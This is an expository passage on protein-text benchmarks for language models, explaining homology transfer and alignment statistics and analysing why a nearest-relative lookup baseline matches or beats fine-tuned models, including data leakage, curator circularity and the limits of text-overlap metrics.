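# Language models on protein-text benchmarks: understanding, memorised relatives and retrieval baselines

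## Protein sequences, related proteins and what a high score could mean

A protein-text benchmark gives a language model the amino-acid sequences of proteins and asks it to describe each protein or answer a question about it. A scoring program compares the model's text with a reference answer, usually from Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of the UniProt protein database. Such models are of practical interest because laboratories sequence proteins far faster than they can study them. *Protein2Text* (Jararweh, Macaulay and colleagues, 2025) reports over 227 million known sequences, of which 99.7% remain poorly characterised. A model that could reliably describe a protein from its sequence would help experimenters decide which proteins to study first.

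Many models score well on these benchmarks, but in *Rethinking Text-based Protein Understanding*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a lookup baseline does as well or better on several of them. The baseline finds the most similar protein in the training data and returns its annotation as the answer, without training on the task or writing any text of its own. So a high score might mean that a model has learned to read sequences, or only that it has learned to do roughly what the lookup does, and it takes some biology to tell which.

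### Why related proteins often do the same job

Proteins are chains of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. Biologists give each kind a letter, so they can write a protein as a string, typically a few hundred letters long. They call each amino acid in the chain a residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, and that shape and the chemistry of a few residues in key positions determine what the protein can do. In an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, those residues sit in a pocket called the active site, where the reaction takes place.

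Organisms copy their genes with occasional errors, so over millions of years one ancestral protein leaves descendants in many species, with sequences that differ in places. Proteins that share a common ancestor are called homologs, and a group of homologs is a family. Natural selection tends to remove changes that break a useful protein, so homologs usually keep the ancestral structure and often the ancestral function. Many proteins consist of several domains, which are stretches that fold on their own. Evolution has recombined these domains, so different parts of one protein can belong to different families.

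Homology transfer means answering a question about a protein with the annotation of a related one. Punta and Ofran (2008), in *The Rough Guide to In Silico Function Prediction*, called it the most widely used approach to predicting function, and it still is. According to Percudani and De Rito (2025), in *Predicting Protein Function in the AI and Big Data Era*, the vast majority of functional annotations in sequence databases are based on similarity to a small set of experimentally characterised proteins.

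Common ancestry does not guarantee that two proteins have the same function, however. When a gene is duplicated within a genome, one copy can keep the original function while the other evolves a new one. Such duplicates are called paralogs. Genes that diverged because one species split into two are called orthologs, and the usual advice is to transfer annotations between orthologs where possible. But *Testing the Ortholog Conjecture with Comparative Functional Genomic Data from Mammals* found that neither orthology nor sequence similarity alone predicts function accurately.

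Two proteins from the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, TsaC and YciO, show how misleading a duplicate can be. The enzyme TsaC carries out the first step in a chemical modification of transfer RNA. YciO is probably its paralog, meaning that the two descend from a duplicated gene. It has kept most of TsaC's active-site residues, and a machine-learning predictor gave it TsaC's function. YciO catalyses the reaction in the test tube, but de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, point out that its reported rate is 0.14 nanomolar per minute, 20,000 times lower than TsaC's 2.8 micromolar per minute. YciO does not perform TsaC's function in living cells. Its actual role is unknown, but a positively charged patch on its surface and the genes next to its own in many species suggest that it involves a different kind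 of RNA.

Other homologs have lost their activity entirely. Pseudoenzymes resemble working enzymes but lack the catalytic residues, and *Emerging functions of pseudoenzymes* reports them in more than 20 enzyme families. *Inactive metallopeptidase homologs* estimates that they may make up as much as 10% of a family. Many have taken on other functions, such as holding different proteins together or regulating their active relatives. *Comprehensive annotation of the enzymes of Drosophila melanogaster* found many fruit-fly pseudoenzymes that databases had labelled as enzymes or that were otherwise hard to identify as inactive.

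The annotation of a multi-domain protein may also describe a domain that the query protein lacks. Some proteins have two unrelated functions. For example, η-crystallin is a structural protein in the eye lens of several species and an enzyme in other tissues, and a homolog may have kept only one of these roles.

### Alignment, identity and the odds of a chance match

To find homologs, a program needs a measure of how alike two strings are. An alignment writes one sequence under the other so that corresponding residues share a column, with gaps where one chain has gained or lost residues. Sequence identity is the share of aligned positions at which the two proteins have the same amino acid. Here are the first 25 residues of two proteins that Wu and colleagues print in an appendix, one from a test set and the other from the matching training set, with carets under the differences:

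```
A4WLK4 (test)           MVRIAVVVSEFNYDVTQLMLQKALE
A0A832T310 (training)   MVRLAIVVAEFNYDITQLMLQKAVE
                           ^ ^  ^     ^        ^
```

The two sequences agree at 20 of the 25 positions, or 80%. Four of the five differences are swaps among valine, leucine and isoleucine, three similarly oily amino acids. Over the full 150 residues, which align without a gap, the sequences agree at 127 positions, or about 85%. Both proteins are lumazine synthases, enzymes on the pathway that makes riboflavin (vitamin B2), and their annotations are word-for-word identical. A model that had learned the training protein's annotation, and could tell that the test sequence resembled that protein's, would score perfectly on the test protein.

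At 85% over 150 residues nobody needs statistics. For weaker matches the question is how good an alignment one would expect from unrelated sequences. Search programs such as BLAST and MMseqs2, which scan a database for sequences that align well with a query, add up a score over the aligned pairs: high for identical residues, moderate for exchanges that homologs often show, negative for unlikely exchanges and for gaps. They then convert the score into an E-value, the number of alignments at least that good that a search of this size should produce by chance. NCBI's *The Statistics of Sequence Similarity Scores*, a tutorial from the US centre that maintains BLAST, sets out the theory. For a query of length m, a database of n residues in total and a score S,

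E = K · m · n · e^(−λS)

where K and λ are constants that depend on the scoring system. Doubling the database doubles the number of chance hits, while raising the score cuts it exponentially. If one rescales the score into bits, S′, the constants drop out and E = m · n / 2^S′. Take a query of 150 residues and a database of 200 million, about the size of Swiss-Prot. An alignment worth 30 bits has an E-value of about 28, so a hit of that quality means nothing. At 50 bits the E-value is about 0.00003, and chance is no longer a serious explanation.

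In *The limits of protein sequence comparison?*, Pearson and Sierk (2005) explain why common ancestry can be inferred from a high score. Unrelated sequences get the same scores as random ones, so if a score is clearly not random, the sequences are related. A poor score doesn't show that two proteins are unrelated, because many true homologs also get poor scores.

The region where this happens has a name, the twilight zone, which Rost (1999), in *Twilight zone of protein sequence alignments*, places at 20–35% identity. Rost aligned more than a million pairs of proteins of known structure and checked whether similar sequences went with similar structures. Above roughly 30% identity, 90% of the pairs were homologous by this standard. Below 25%, fewer than 10% were. Length matters as well, since short stretches agree by luck more easily, and Rost proposed a cut-off that depends on the number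 L of aligned residues:

identity (%) = 480 · L^(−0.32 · (1 + e^(−L/1000)))

For 150 residues this gives about 24%, far below the lumazine synthase pair. For 16 residues it gives 83%.

Inside the zone, percent identity is weak evidence that two proteins are related. Pearson and Sierk compared bovine trypsin, a digestive enzyme, with several other proteins. A bacterial protease that descends from the same ancestor matched it at 25% identity over 181 residues. Subtilisin, an unrelated protein with an entirely different fold that evolved the same active-site chemistry independently, also matched at 25%, over 159 residues. Both pairs fall just above Rost's line, but the pairwise search program gave neither match a significant E-value.

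Rost judged matches by shared structure, but shared function is a stricter test. Enzyme databases label each reaction with a four-part EC number, which goes from general to specific, and Punta and Ofran collected estimates of how often homologs agree on it. One study found all four parts conserved in 90% of pairs at 70% sequence identity and in 70% of pairs at 40% identity. A stricter study found this in only 30% of pairs at 50% identity. The estimates differ because the studies used different methods and datasets. Whichever is right, Punta and Ofran conclude that no level of similarity, even 100%, makes it safe to assume that two proteins share a function without other evidence.

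### What the benchmarks ask, and what the model receives

Benchmark items come in two formats. In captioning, the model gets only a sequence and must describe the protein. A perfect caption for the 150-letter sequence of A4WLK4 would name its lumazine synthase activity, its role in making riboflavin, and its location in the riboflavin synthase complex. In question answering, the model gets a question with the sequence. An item for the test protein Q27996 might ask which domains the sequence contains, and the reference answer is that it contains C-type lysozyme domains. For this item too, the training data contains a similar protein, P51782, which matches Q27996 at 87 of 147 positions (about 59%) and has the same answer. *Protein as a Second Language for LLMs* (2025) lists Swiss-Prot and ProteinKG among the captioning collections, and Mol-Instructions, UniProtQA and Protein2Text-QA among those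 for question answering.

Models also differ in how they take in the protein sequence. In the simplest method, researchers put its letters into the prompt as ordinary text and fine-tune the language model on pairs of sequences and answers. But general language models have been trained on few such strings. *ProtT3* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to address this weakness. It passes the sequence to a protein language model, which is trained only on amino-acid sequences, and a connecting network called a projector translates the result into vectors that the text model can process as if they were words.

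Protein2Text has the same design. Its encoder is ESM-2, a protein language model with about 650 million parameters, which produces one vector per residue. A second component compresses these into 128 vectors, whatever the length of the protein, and a matrix maps them into the space of the text model's word vectors. Jararweh and colleagues first trained only the connecting parts, on 394,000 sequences with their UniProt descriptions. They then fine-tuned the text model on questions and answers that another language model had generated from published articles.

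The remaining option is to put retrieved records in the prompt. Wu and colleagues' system searches a database for similar proteins and gives a general-purpose language model their annotations, each labelled as high, medium or low confidence, but not their sequences. *Unlocking Biological Workflows for Robust Protein-Text Question Answering* (2026) describes a later system of this kind that filters the retrieved records before they reach the model. Such systems use homology transfer by design, whereas with the other two kinds of model one has to find out whether it is happening.

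### Four ways to be right

A model that describes A4WLK4 correctly could be relying on record recall, which means answering from a memorised entry about that protein. Language models train on enormous amounts of text, which may include public databases. Restricting a test to recently created database entries only partly helps, because the sequence or its annotation may have appeared elsewhere before the entry did, as *Generative reasoning emulating expert curation moves protein functional annotation beyond pattern matching* (2026) notes.

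Alternatively, the model could have used homology transfer from the training protein A0A832T310. This would not require an explicit search, because a network that maps similar inputs to similar outputs already does it.

Alternatively, the model may recognise the family from features that pairwise alignment misses. Such features exist. A profile, which records the residues found at each position across a family, finds relatives that a search with any single member would miss. In Pearson and Sierk's comparison, pairwise search recovered about 25% of the known homologs for the median family, the profile method PSI-BLAST about 40%, and a method that compares profiles with profiles around 60%. Profile-profile comparison gives the bacterial relative of trypsin, which pairwise search misses, an E-value of about 10⁻¹³. Percudani and De Rito expect the internal representations of protein language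 models to reveal patterns that traditional methods overlook, so a model with such an encoder may have this ability before any training on text.

Finally, the model might track what individual residues do, for example that a particular residue binds the substrate and that the reaction would stop without it. This is closest to what most people would mean by reading a sequence.

All four explanations predict the same correct answer for the lumazine synthase item, so a benchmark full of such items can't be used to tell which explanation is right. Their predictions differ under two kinds of conditions.

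| Explanation | The test protein has no close relative in training | Someone changes one residue |
|---|---|---|
| Record recall | Right if the model has met this protein's own entry, wrong otherwise | The answer holds or collapses depending on how exact a match recall needs, whatever the residue does |
| Homology transfer | Wrong, often with the fluent annotation of an unsuitable protein | Same answer, because the closest relative is still the closest |
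| Family recognition | Right about the family if training covered it, less reliable on the specific function | Usually the same answer, unless the residue belongs to the family's signature |
| Residue tracking | Can be right if the functional site is recognisable | New answer if the residue is essential, same answer if it is not |

Testing a model on proteins without close relatives is not enough by itself, and neither is changing residues. Success on a protein without close relatives in the training set is evidence against homology transfer, but the model could still have recalled the protein's database record or recognised its family. Changing a residue is informative only if the residue is well chosen. The two lumazine synthases differ at 23 positions and have the same function, so a model is right to give the same answer after most substitutions. A change at a catalytic residue is a better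 test because the sequence still aligns almost perfectly with its relatives, but the correct answer is different. Pseudoenzymes are natural examples of such changes.

Family recognition is also easy to mistake for residue tracking. de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues examined which residues most influenced DeepECTransformer, the predictor that misjudged YciO (it outputs EC numbers and no text). Its correct predictions depended mostly on a small number of residues, often catalytic or conserved ones, while no residues stood out in its incorrect predictions. This pattern is consistent with residue tracking, but catalytic residues are also among the most conserved in a family, so a model that used them only to identify the family would show it too. Residue tracking is not always enough either, since a model that relied only on the active site would also have got YciO wrong.

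### Is homology transfer a shortcut?

A shortcut solution is a rule that gives right answers on a benchmark because of some regularity in its data, and fails when that regularity is absent. Guessing a common label is a clear example. DeepECTransformer labelled 12 of 453 *E. coli* proteins of unknown function as histidine kinases, but none of the 12 has any sequence similarity to a histidine kinase family. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suspect that the model defaulted to labels that were frequent in its training data.

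Homology transfer is harder to classify as a shortcut. Two lumazine synthases have similar sequences because both descend from one enzyme and selection has preserved what that enzyme did. Wu and colleagues argue that overlap between training and test proteins lets a model do well by matching on "superficial sequence similarity", without biological understanding. But similarity inherited in this way is hardly superficial, and using it is unlike recognising cows in images by the grass behind them. Biologists rely on the same inference every day, so it would be odd to call it cheating only when a model does it. Recognising a very distant relative, deep in the "twilight zone" of sequence similarity, also takes knowledge of what a family conserves.

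There are two good replies. One is that curators may have filled in many of the reference answers by homology transfer. If so, a model that transfers annotations will agree with those answers by construction, even where they are wrong, so its agreement is weak evidence that it has the biology right.

The other reply is that biologists treat a borrowed annotation as a hypothesis and look for reasons to reject it. When de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues checked the 453 predictions by hand, they judged 245 inconsistent with existing evidence, and many of the errors were of a kind that human annotators avoid. For example, the predictor labelled the protein YjhQ a mycothiol synthase, although *E. coli* does not produce mycothiol and lacks the other genes of the pathway, which an alignment would not reveal.

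Whether homology transfer counts as a shortcut depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Transfer is a legitimate way to draft annotations for a newly sequenced bacterium, and the only objection to using a language model for it is that MMseqs2 needs less compute. It is a shortcut if the benchmark is meant to show that the model works out function from the sequence, because transfer gives the same answer for a working enzyme and for a near-identical relative that has lost its catalytic residue. Transfer could be called a modest form of understanding, but it doesn't include judging when a relative is a poor guide to function, which is most of what a biologist adds to the search program.

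## Looking up the closest training protein against fine-tuned language models

Wu and colleagues measured how well homology transfer alone performs. They ran the lookup baseline on four benchmarks (Mol-Instructions, UniProtQA, Swiss-Prot captioning and ProteinKG25) and compared its scores with those of language models trained for the same tasks.

### How the lookup works

The baseline needs one file of test sequences and one of training sequences. The authors' code repository, IDEA-XL's *RAPM*, gives the search command. Apart from a flag that silences progress messages, it amounts to this:

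```
mmseqs easy-search test.fasta train.fasta result.m8 tmp --max-accept 1 -e 1e5
```

For each test protein, MMseqs2 looks for training proteins that share short stretches of letters with it. It scores these candidates with quick alignments that allow no gaps, then computes full alignments in order of those scores. With the option `--max-accept 1`, it stops searching for a query as soon as one full alignment passes, so the accepted protein is usually the one with the best full alignment. A script then submits that protein's label as the answer.

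The E-value limit of 1e5, or 100,000, is so loose that the baseline almost always returns an answer. For a 150-residue query and a database the size of Swiss-Prot, it allows alignments scoring as low as about 18 bits, and a search should find 100,000 alignments at least that good by chance. When a test protein has no relative in the training set, lookup returns the annotation of an unrelated protein, and its scores include those answers.

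A variant replaces alignment with the protein language model ESM-2. The script averages ESM-2's per-residue vectors into one vector per protein, then finds the training protein whose vector is closest by cosine distance and copies its label.

According to Wu and colleagues, MMseqs2 makes 100 million comparisons within a minute on one CPU. Fine-tuning with the settings in their appendix takes about 15 hours per task on four workstation GPUs.

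Each task also has its own pool of candidates, so for a question from the catalytic-activity task, the search covers only the training proteins from that task.

### The scores, column by column

Mol-Instructions has four tasks in which a model must write about a given protein. The metric is ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with the reference. A score of 100 means the answer and the reference are identical.

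| Method | Function | Description | Domain | Catalytic activity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica-1.3B | 7.1 | 48.2 | 55.3 | 30.2 | 35.2 |
| ProLLaMA-7B | 48.6 | 20.3 | 46.7 | 39.3 | 38.7 |
| Mol-Instructions-7B | 43.0 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 | 46.2 |
| EvoLLaMA-8.8B | 48.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 |
| BioGPT-347M | 50.9 | 49.7 | 55.4 | 54.2 | 52.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1 | 54.2 | 51.2 | 59.6 | 54.2 |
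| BioT5+ (252M) | 56.6 | 68.0 | 53.4 | 71.8 | 62.4 |
| FAPM-10B | 60.9 | 64.0 | 52.7 | 76.0 | 63.4 |
| Lookup, ESM-2 | 59.7 | 74.9 | 54.5 | 75.2 | 66.0 |
| Lookup, MMseqs2 | 60.2 | 76.0 | 55.2 | 75.6 | 66.7 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that all current deep learning methods underperform retrieval on these benchmarks. This holds for the average scores but not for every task. FAPM, which connects a protein encoder to a language model, scores slightly higher than MMseqs2 on function and catalytic activity. BioGPT, a small model trained on biomedical papers, and Galactica score slightly higher on domains. None of these leads exceeds 0.7 points and the table has no error bars, so it is safest to call them ties.

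On the description task, lookup scores 76.0, against 68.0 for BioT5+, the best of the models, and 64.0 for FAPM. That 12-point difference accounts for most of lookup's overall lead over FAPM. On the other three tasks, lookup averages 63.7 and FAPM 63.2. BioT5+ trails lookup on all four tasks, and the description task accounts for just under half of the total gap.

The domain scores barely separate the methods, since they all lie between 46.0 and 55.4. Galactica beats lookup on domain even though it scores 7.1 on function. This is a reason to suspect that the domain score depends largely on stock phrasing, a known weakness of ROUGE-L.

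On Mol-Instructions, the best model of the group, FAPM, roughly ties with lookup on three tasks and clearly loses on one. Wu and colleagues similarly write that multimodal models "merely match" retrieval, although EvoLLaMA, the other multimodal model in their comparison, is far behind. Even a tie is remarkable, because FAPM has ten billion parameters and was trained to annotate proteins, while lookup involves no learning.

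Lookup's leads on the other benchmarks are larger. On UniProtQA it averages 88.2, and the best model, BioMedGPT-10B, averages 62.0. These averages are over four text-overlap scores for the same set of answers, so they aren't comparable with the Mol-Instructions averages, which are over four tasks. Lookup leads by 28 to 31 points on BLEU-2, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L but by only 16 on METEOR. METEOR gives some credit for synonyms and related word forms, so part of the gap is probably due to wording.

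Lookup averages 78.3 on the two captioning sets, compared with 66.2 for ProtT3. Most of that lead comes from Swiss-Prot, where lookup is ahead by 20.7 points on BLEU-2 and 18.5 on ROUGE-L. On ProteinKG25, whose descriptions draw on a standard vocabulary of protein functions, lookup leads by less than five points on each score.

### Which scores Wu and colleagues produced themselves

The model rows for UniProtQA are the figures from *BioMedGPT* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) multiplied by 100. Ideally, one team would have run every method on the same test items and scored all the answers with the same script. A BLEU-4 score of 0.002 for an untrained Llama 2 chat model was also converted to 2.0 instead of 0.2, though this error does not change anything important.

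More importantly, Wu and colleagues mislabel one row, listing "Llama2-7B-SFT" as a text-only model fine-tuned on the benchmark. It is the Llama 2 chat model with a protein encoder attached, which Luo and colleagues put through the same alignment training as BioMedGPT-10B. They froze the language model during that training and trained only the parts that feed it. BioMedGPT's language model had additional training on 4.2 million biomedical articles, but before the alignment. UniProtQA therefore has no result for a language model whose weights were trained on its answers. The widest gap in the whole comparison is between lookup and two models from 2023 with frozen language components.

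The published scores also look odd, because Luo and colleagues report a higher ROUGE-2 (shared word pairs) than ROUGE-1 (shared single words) for both trained models. Every shared pair contains two shared words, so a standard scoring script should almost never produce this pattern on average. If Wu and colleagues scored lookup with a different script, that difference could explain some of the 26-point gap, though probably not most of it.

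The Mol-Instructions scores seem to come from more than one source. Wu and colleagues describe fine-tuning models on the training data before testing them, and four of the model names end in "SFT", for supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that they ran those four themselves. But all eight task scores for Mol-Instructions-7B and EvoLLaMA are whole numbers, which is very unlikely for scores reported to one decimal place. Those two rows probably come from an earlier publication that rounded to whole numbers.

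It is unclear how well the new training runs went. Galactica's 7.1 on function, next to 55.3 on domains, looks more like a failed run or a formatting problem than a limit on what the model could learn. For models with more than 7 billion parameters, the appendix specifies LoRA, which saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged, with a low rank of 8 and two epochs of training. More thorough fine-tuning might well have raised Llama-3.1-8B's score above 54.2. FAPM and BioT5+ are the better test of lookup because they are harder to beat. All of the models date from 2022 to 2024, and today's general-purpose models are far more capable.

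### How the benchmarks were built

Fang, Liang and colleagues (2023) took most of the protein entries in their benchmark, *Mol-Instructions*, from Swiss-Prot. They added high-scoring annotations from TrEMBL, the much larger part of UniProt that curators have not reviewed. To remove redundant sequences, they clustered the proteins at 90% similarity and kept one well-annotated protein from each cluster.

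The 90% identity threshold removes only near-copies, although Fang and colleagues describe the filtered data as "devoid of redundancies". The two lumazine synthases from the previous section are 85% identical, so both can pass the filter, as can the two lysozymes, which are 59% identical. The collection has about 505,000 protein instructions covering 13,563 protein families, an average of roughly 37 per family. Many families have fewer proteins than this average, because one protein can appear in several instructions and some functions are much rarer than others. Fang and colleagues then split the data into training, validation and test sets, and they mention no step to keep each family within a single set.

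UniProtQA has even less protection against similar proteins appearing in both the training and test data. Luo and colleagues collected 569,516 proteins, about as many as Swiss-Prot contains, and wrote 1,891,506 question-answer pairs about their functions, official names, families and locations in the cell. They split the data randomly 8:1:1 and describe no filter for similar sequences. They also don't specify whether they split by protein or by question-answer pair. If they split by pair, a model could have trained on a protein's name and family before being tested on the same protein's function.

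It is easy to work out what a random division does to families. Under an 8:1:1 split, each relative of a test protein has an 80% chance of landing in the training set. If the test protein has k relatives in the collection, the chance that none of them lands there is

P(no relative in training) = 0.2^k

A test protein with one relative in the database has a 20% chance of having no relative in the training set. The chance falls to 4% with two relatives and 0.8% with three, so only proteins with almost no relatives in the database are likely to reach the test set without one to copy from.

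Random division is the default in machine learning, and it is a valid way to estimate how well a method will do on more proteins from the same collection. But a laboratory that turns to a model for help often has a protein unlike any in the collection, and for that protein the estimate is too optimistic.

### What the leakage rate measures

To explain why lookup beats the models, Wu and colleagues first examine the overlap between training and test data. They plot the proteins' ESM-2 vectors with t-SNE, which flattens high-dimensional data into a map and tries to keep neighbours together. The proteins form distinct clusters that contain both training and test examples, as one would expect if the split had put members of the same protein family in both sets.

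IDEA-XL then computes label leakage, the share of test proteins whose correct answer is also the answer of their closest training protein. Mol-Instructions contains several wordings of the same fact, so for that benchmark IDEA-XL counts two answers as the same if their underlying annotations match. Leakage exceeds 50% on most tasks and 95% on some, with a high of 97.7% on UniProtQA's question about protein families.

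These leakage rates are striking, but they explain less of the lookup baseline's success than Wu and colleagues suggest. The leakage rate is the share of test proteins for which copying the label of the closest training protein gives exactly the right label, so it is the baseline's accuracy under a stricter scoring rule. Saying that lookup does well because leakage is high is therefore close to circular. The explanation has to come from the split and the annotations.

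The rate also has no zero point. Two unrelated proteins will sometimes have the same label simply because the label is common. If a fraction p_i of the proteins carries label i, two proteins drawn at random agree with probability

P(agreement by chance) = Σ p_i²

If 40% of the proteins in a location task belonged in the cytoplasm, random pairs would share a label at least 16% of the time, even with no similarity between their sequences. A leakage rate of 50% would therefore mean less on such a task than on one with thousands of rare labels. One could correct for this by repeating the measurement with a randomly chosen training protein instead of the closest one.

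There are so many protein families that chance agreement on the family question must be tiny, so nearly all of the 97.7% is due to real similarity. But a protein family is by definition a group of homologs, so asking for a protein's family is asking which proteins it is related to. Sequence search is the right way to answer that, and it seems harsh to call its success leakage. A stricter split would not fix the question either. If each family were placed entirely in training or entirely in test, the correct family names for the test proteins would never appear in the training answers, and a model could only produce them from knowledge acquired elsewhere.

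A high leakage rate leaves little room for a better method to outperform lookup. Where lookup already gets 97.7% of the labels right, even a perfect model could beat it on at most 2.3% of the proteins. Tasks with lower leakage are better tests. If lookup misses the exact label for, say, 40% of the test proteins, a model that had learned more than lookup provides would have many chances to beat it. On Mol-Instructions, where lookup's ROUGE-L scores range from 55 to 76, no model beat lookup by more than a fraction of a point. This is better evidence for the sceptical view than the 97.7% figure.

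### Reference answers that curators copied from relatives

Lookup has a further advantage because curators often wrote the reference answers in a similar way, by copying annotations between proteins with similar sequences. Suppose a laboratory establishes the function of protein A by experiment. A curator notices that B, C and D have similar sequences and gives them A's annotation too, frequently in the same words. If a benchmark then places B in the test set and C in the training set, lookup finds C, copies its annotation and gets full marks, even though no one has studied B.

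UniProt entries often note that an annotation was inferred from a related protein or by software. In an example from Luo and colleagues, the reference answer for CKL10_ARATH, a casein kinase from thale cress, ends with "(By similarity)", the curators' tag for a statement based on a related protein. BioMedGPT-10B's answer ends with the same tag. The model consulted no related protein when generating its answer, so it had evidently learned the tag as part of the usual wording. In the lysozyme example from Wu and colleagues, the reference answer about domains is marked as based on computational analysis, so the model's task for that item is to reproduce another program's output.

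Researchers also use homology transfer to evaluate designed proteins. Fang and colleagues had their model design a protein with a requested function, then used BLAST to check whether it would have that function. The closest natural protein matched at 40.9% identity and had a similar sequence in the regions that matter for binding, which they took as a sign that the design might have the intended enzyme activity. This is a sensible check when no experiment is available, but it means they judged the result by the same method that produced the training answers.

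This circularity can penalise a better method. If the curator wrongly assigned A's function to B, lookup would get credit for repeating the mistake, while a model that correctly predicted that B had lost the function would be marked wrong.

However, circularity alone can't explain why lookup beats the models, since they trained on the same annotations and should benefit too. The lead more likely comes from wording. When two relatives have the same curated sentence, lookup reproduces it exactly, while a model has to generate it word by word and can lose points for a paraphrase. Luo and colleagues give the example of a human herpesvirus enzyme that makes a precursor of thymidine nucleotides and keeps uracil out of the viral DNA. BioMedGPT-10B's answer describes a role in making thymidine monophosphate, a building block of DNA. This is partly right, but it shares few words with the reference.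 If the training set contained a related viral enzyme with the reference sentence in its entry, lookup would score 100.

One could reduce the circularity by keeping only test proteins whose annotations UniProt marks as based on experiments. The training answers could still be copies, but the test answers would record laboratory observations.

### Comparing the two methods protein by protein

Two methods with the same average score might succeed on entirely different proteins. Wu and colleagues therefore made a scatter plot of the lookup answer's ROUGE-L score against that of a language model's answer, with one point per test protein.

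Most points lie on the side of the diagonal where lookup scores higher, and they fall into three clusters, one where both methods fail, one where only lookup is right, and one where both do well. Wu and colleagues report no cluster where only the model is right. Such a cluster would have shown that the model had learned something the closest relative doesn't supply.

It is not entirely clear which task the plot covers, because it is labelled "Protein Function" in the text but "General Function" in the caption, which may be another name for the description task. If it is the description task, the plot shows the task on which lookup has its largest lead. If it is the function task, the pattern can't be typical of FAPM, which has a slightly higher average than lookup on that task.

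From the plot, Wu and colleagues infer that fine-tuned models are mainly "a less effective substitute for retrieval approaches". This is a fair judgement of the plotted model's usefulness, since someone who already had the lookup answers would gain little from adding the model's. But they also write that models trained on these benchmarks mostly memorise features of the dataset, and the plot can't establish how the models arrive at their answers.

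One reason is that some proteins are easy for any competent method. A protein from a large, uniformly annotated family has many close relatives to copy from, and a model would also learn to recognise its family from general features. Lookup will fail on a protein with a unique annotation, and a model that understands the sequence will probably fail too if its training data lacked the right words. So two methods that work in different ways could still produce the clusters where both succeed and both fail.

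The cluster of proteins that only lookup gets right is evidence against the idea that lookup and the fine-tuned model do the same thing, because a model that faithfully copied the closest relative would have got those proteins right too. The model may be doing an approximate lookup that mixes the annotations of several training proteins, or it may be doing something else badly, and the plot is compatible with both.

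The scores of the two lookup variants don't show how differently they work. MMseqs2 aligns residues, while ESM-2 retrieval compares averaged vectors from a neural network, yet their scores differ by no more than 1.1 points on any Mol-Instructions task.

The model's wrong answers would reveal more than its right ones about whether it relies on homology transfer. When a test protein's closest training relative has a different annotation from the reference, a model that relies on homology transfer should tend to give the relative's annotation. With thousands of possible annotations, the model and the lookup would rarely make the same mistake by coincidence. The scatter plot can't show whether they make the same mistakes, because both of its axes measure agreement with the reference. Comparing the model's answers directly with the lookup answers would show this, although a shared mistake could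 still come from recognising the family as a whole.

### When all the tasks share one pool

All of the lookup scores above depend on telling the search program which task each question belongs to. Wu and colleagues removed this information by merging the Mol-Instructions training sets into a single pool.

| Lookup method | Function | Description | Domain | Catalytic activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
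| MMseqs2, separate pools | 60.2 | 76.0 | 55.2 | 75.6 |
| MMseqs2, one pool | 40.0 (−34%) | 25.4 (−67%) | 36.7 (−34%) | 37.6 (−50%) |
| ESM-2, separate pools | 59.7 | 74.9 | 54.5 | 75.2 |
| ESM-2, one pool | 38.7 (−35%) | 17.6 (−77%) | 36.7 (−33%) | 26.8 (−64%) |

With one pool, MMseqs2 loses between 34% and 67% of its score, and its average falls from 66.7 to 34.9, below that of every trained model in the comparison, including Galactica. Its score drops most on the description task, which had given lookup its lead.

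Lookup compares sequences and ignores the question, so in a merged pool the closest protein may come with an answer about its domains when the question was about the reaction the test protein catalyses. The closest protein could even be the test protein itself, paired with the wrong kind of answer, because one UniProt entry can supply items to several tasks and may be in the test set of one and the training set of another.

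Wu and colleagues argue that separate pools are impractical because real tasks are varied and keep changing. This is a good objection if users can ask anything they like, but it's much weaker for a benchmark with four fixed types of question, where one could store each answer with its question type and filter before searching. The drop shows that lookup needs a way to identify what is being asked, which a language model can provide by reading the English part of the prompt. The drop is no evidence that the model is any better at reading the protein.

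Lookup would still have limits even with perfect filtering. It returns a single record, so it can't combine one relative that resembles the first half of a protein with another that resembles the second. It also can't return an annotation that its database doesn't contain. *Unlocking Biological Workflows for Robust Protein-Text Question Answering* similarly argues that retrieval from fixed, curated collections covers only part of what is known and works poorly for unfamiliar proteins. Later researchers have mostly responded by trying to improve retrieval. *QProtFuse* (2026), for example, cites the comparison by Wu and colleagues and trains a retriever that can rerank the proteins it finds using their annotations.

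## Why text-overlap scores can rank a wrong answer above a right one

Almost every score in the lookup comparison measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. Researchers designed these measures for other purposes, ROUGE for summaries and BLEU for machine translation. Neither gives the name of a protein's function more weight than the words around it, which is a serious problem on a benchmark like Mol-Instructions, where the answers consist of stock sentences containing a few biological terms.

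### How ROUGE-L and BLEU count words

ROUGE-L starts from the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of m words and an answer of n words,

recall R = LCS / m

precision P = LCS / n

ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R) = 2 · LCS / (m + n)

Lin's *ROUGE* scores two answers against the reference "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" scores 0.75 because it has three of the reference's four words in the same order. "The gunman kill police" still scores 0.5, even though it reverses who killed whom.

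BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram earns credit at most as many times as the reference contains it, so repeating a correct word doesn't help. Precision alone would favour very short answers, so a brevity penalty BP lowers the score when the answer's length c is less than the reference's length r:

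BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

If any of the four precisions is zero, their product is zero. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues avoid most zeros in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (2002) by adding up the counts over the whole test set before dividing. Smoothed versions of BLEU replace zero counts with small positive numbers.

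### The ABC transporter example

Wu and colleagues give an example from the domain task. The reference answer begins "Upon evaluating your submitted sequence, our predictive algorithms suggest the presence of" and then gives the actual answer, "ABC transporter domains". These domains belong to a large family of proteins that move molecules across membranes.

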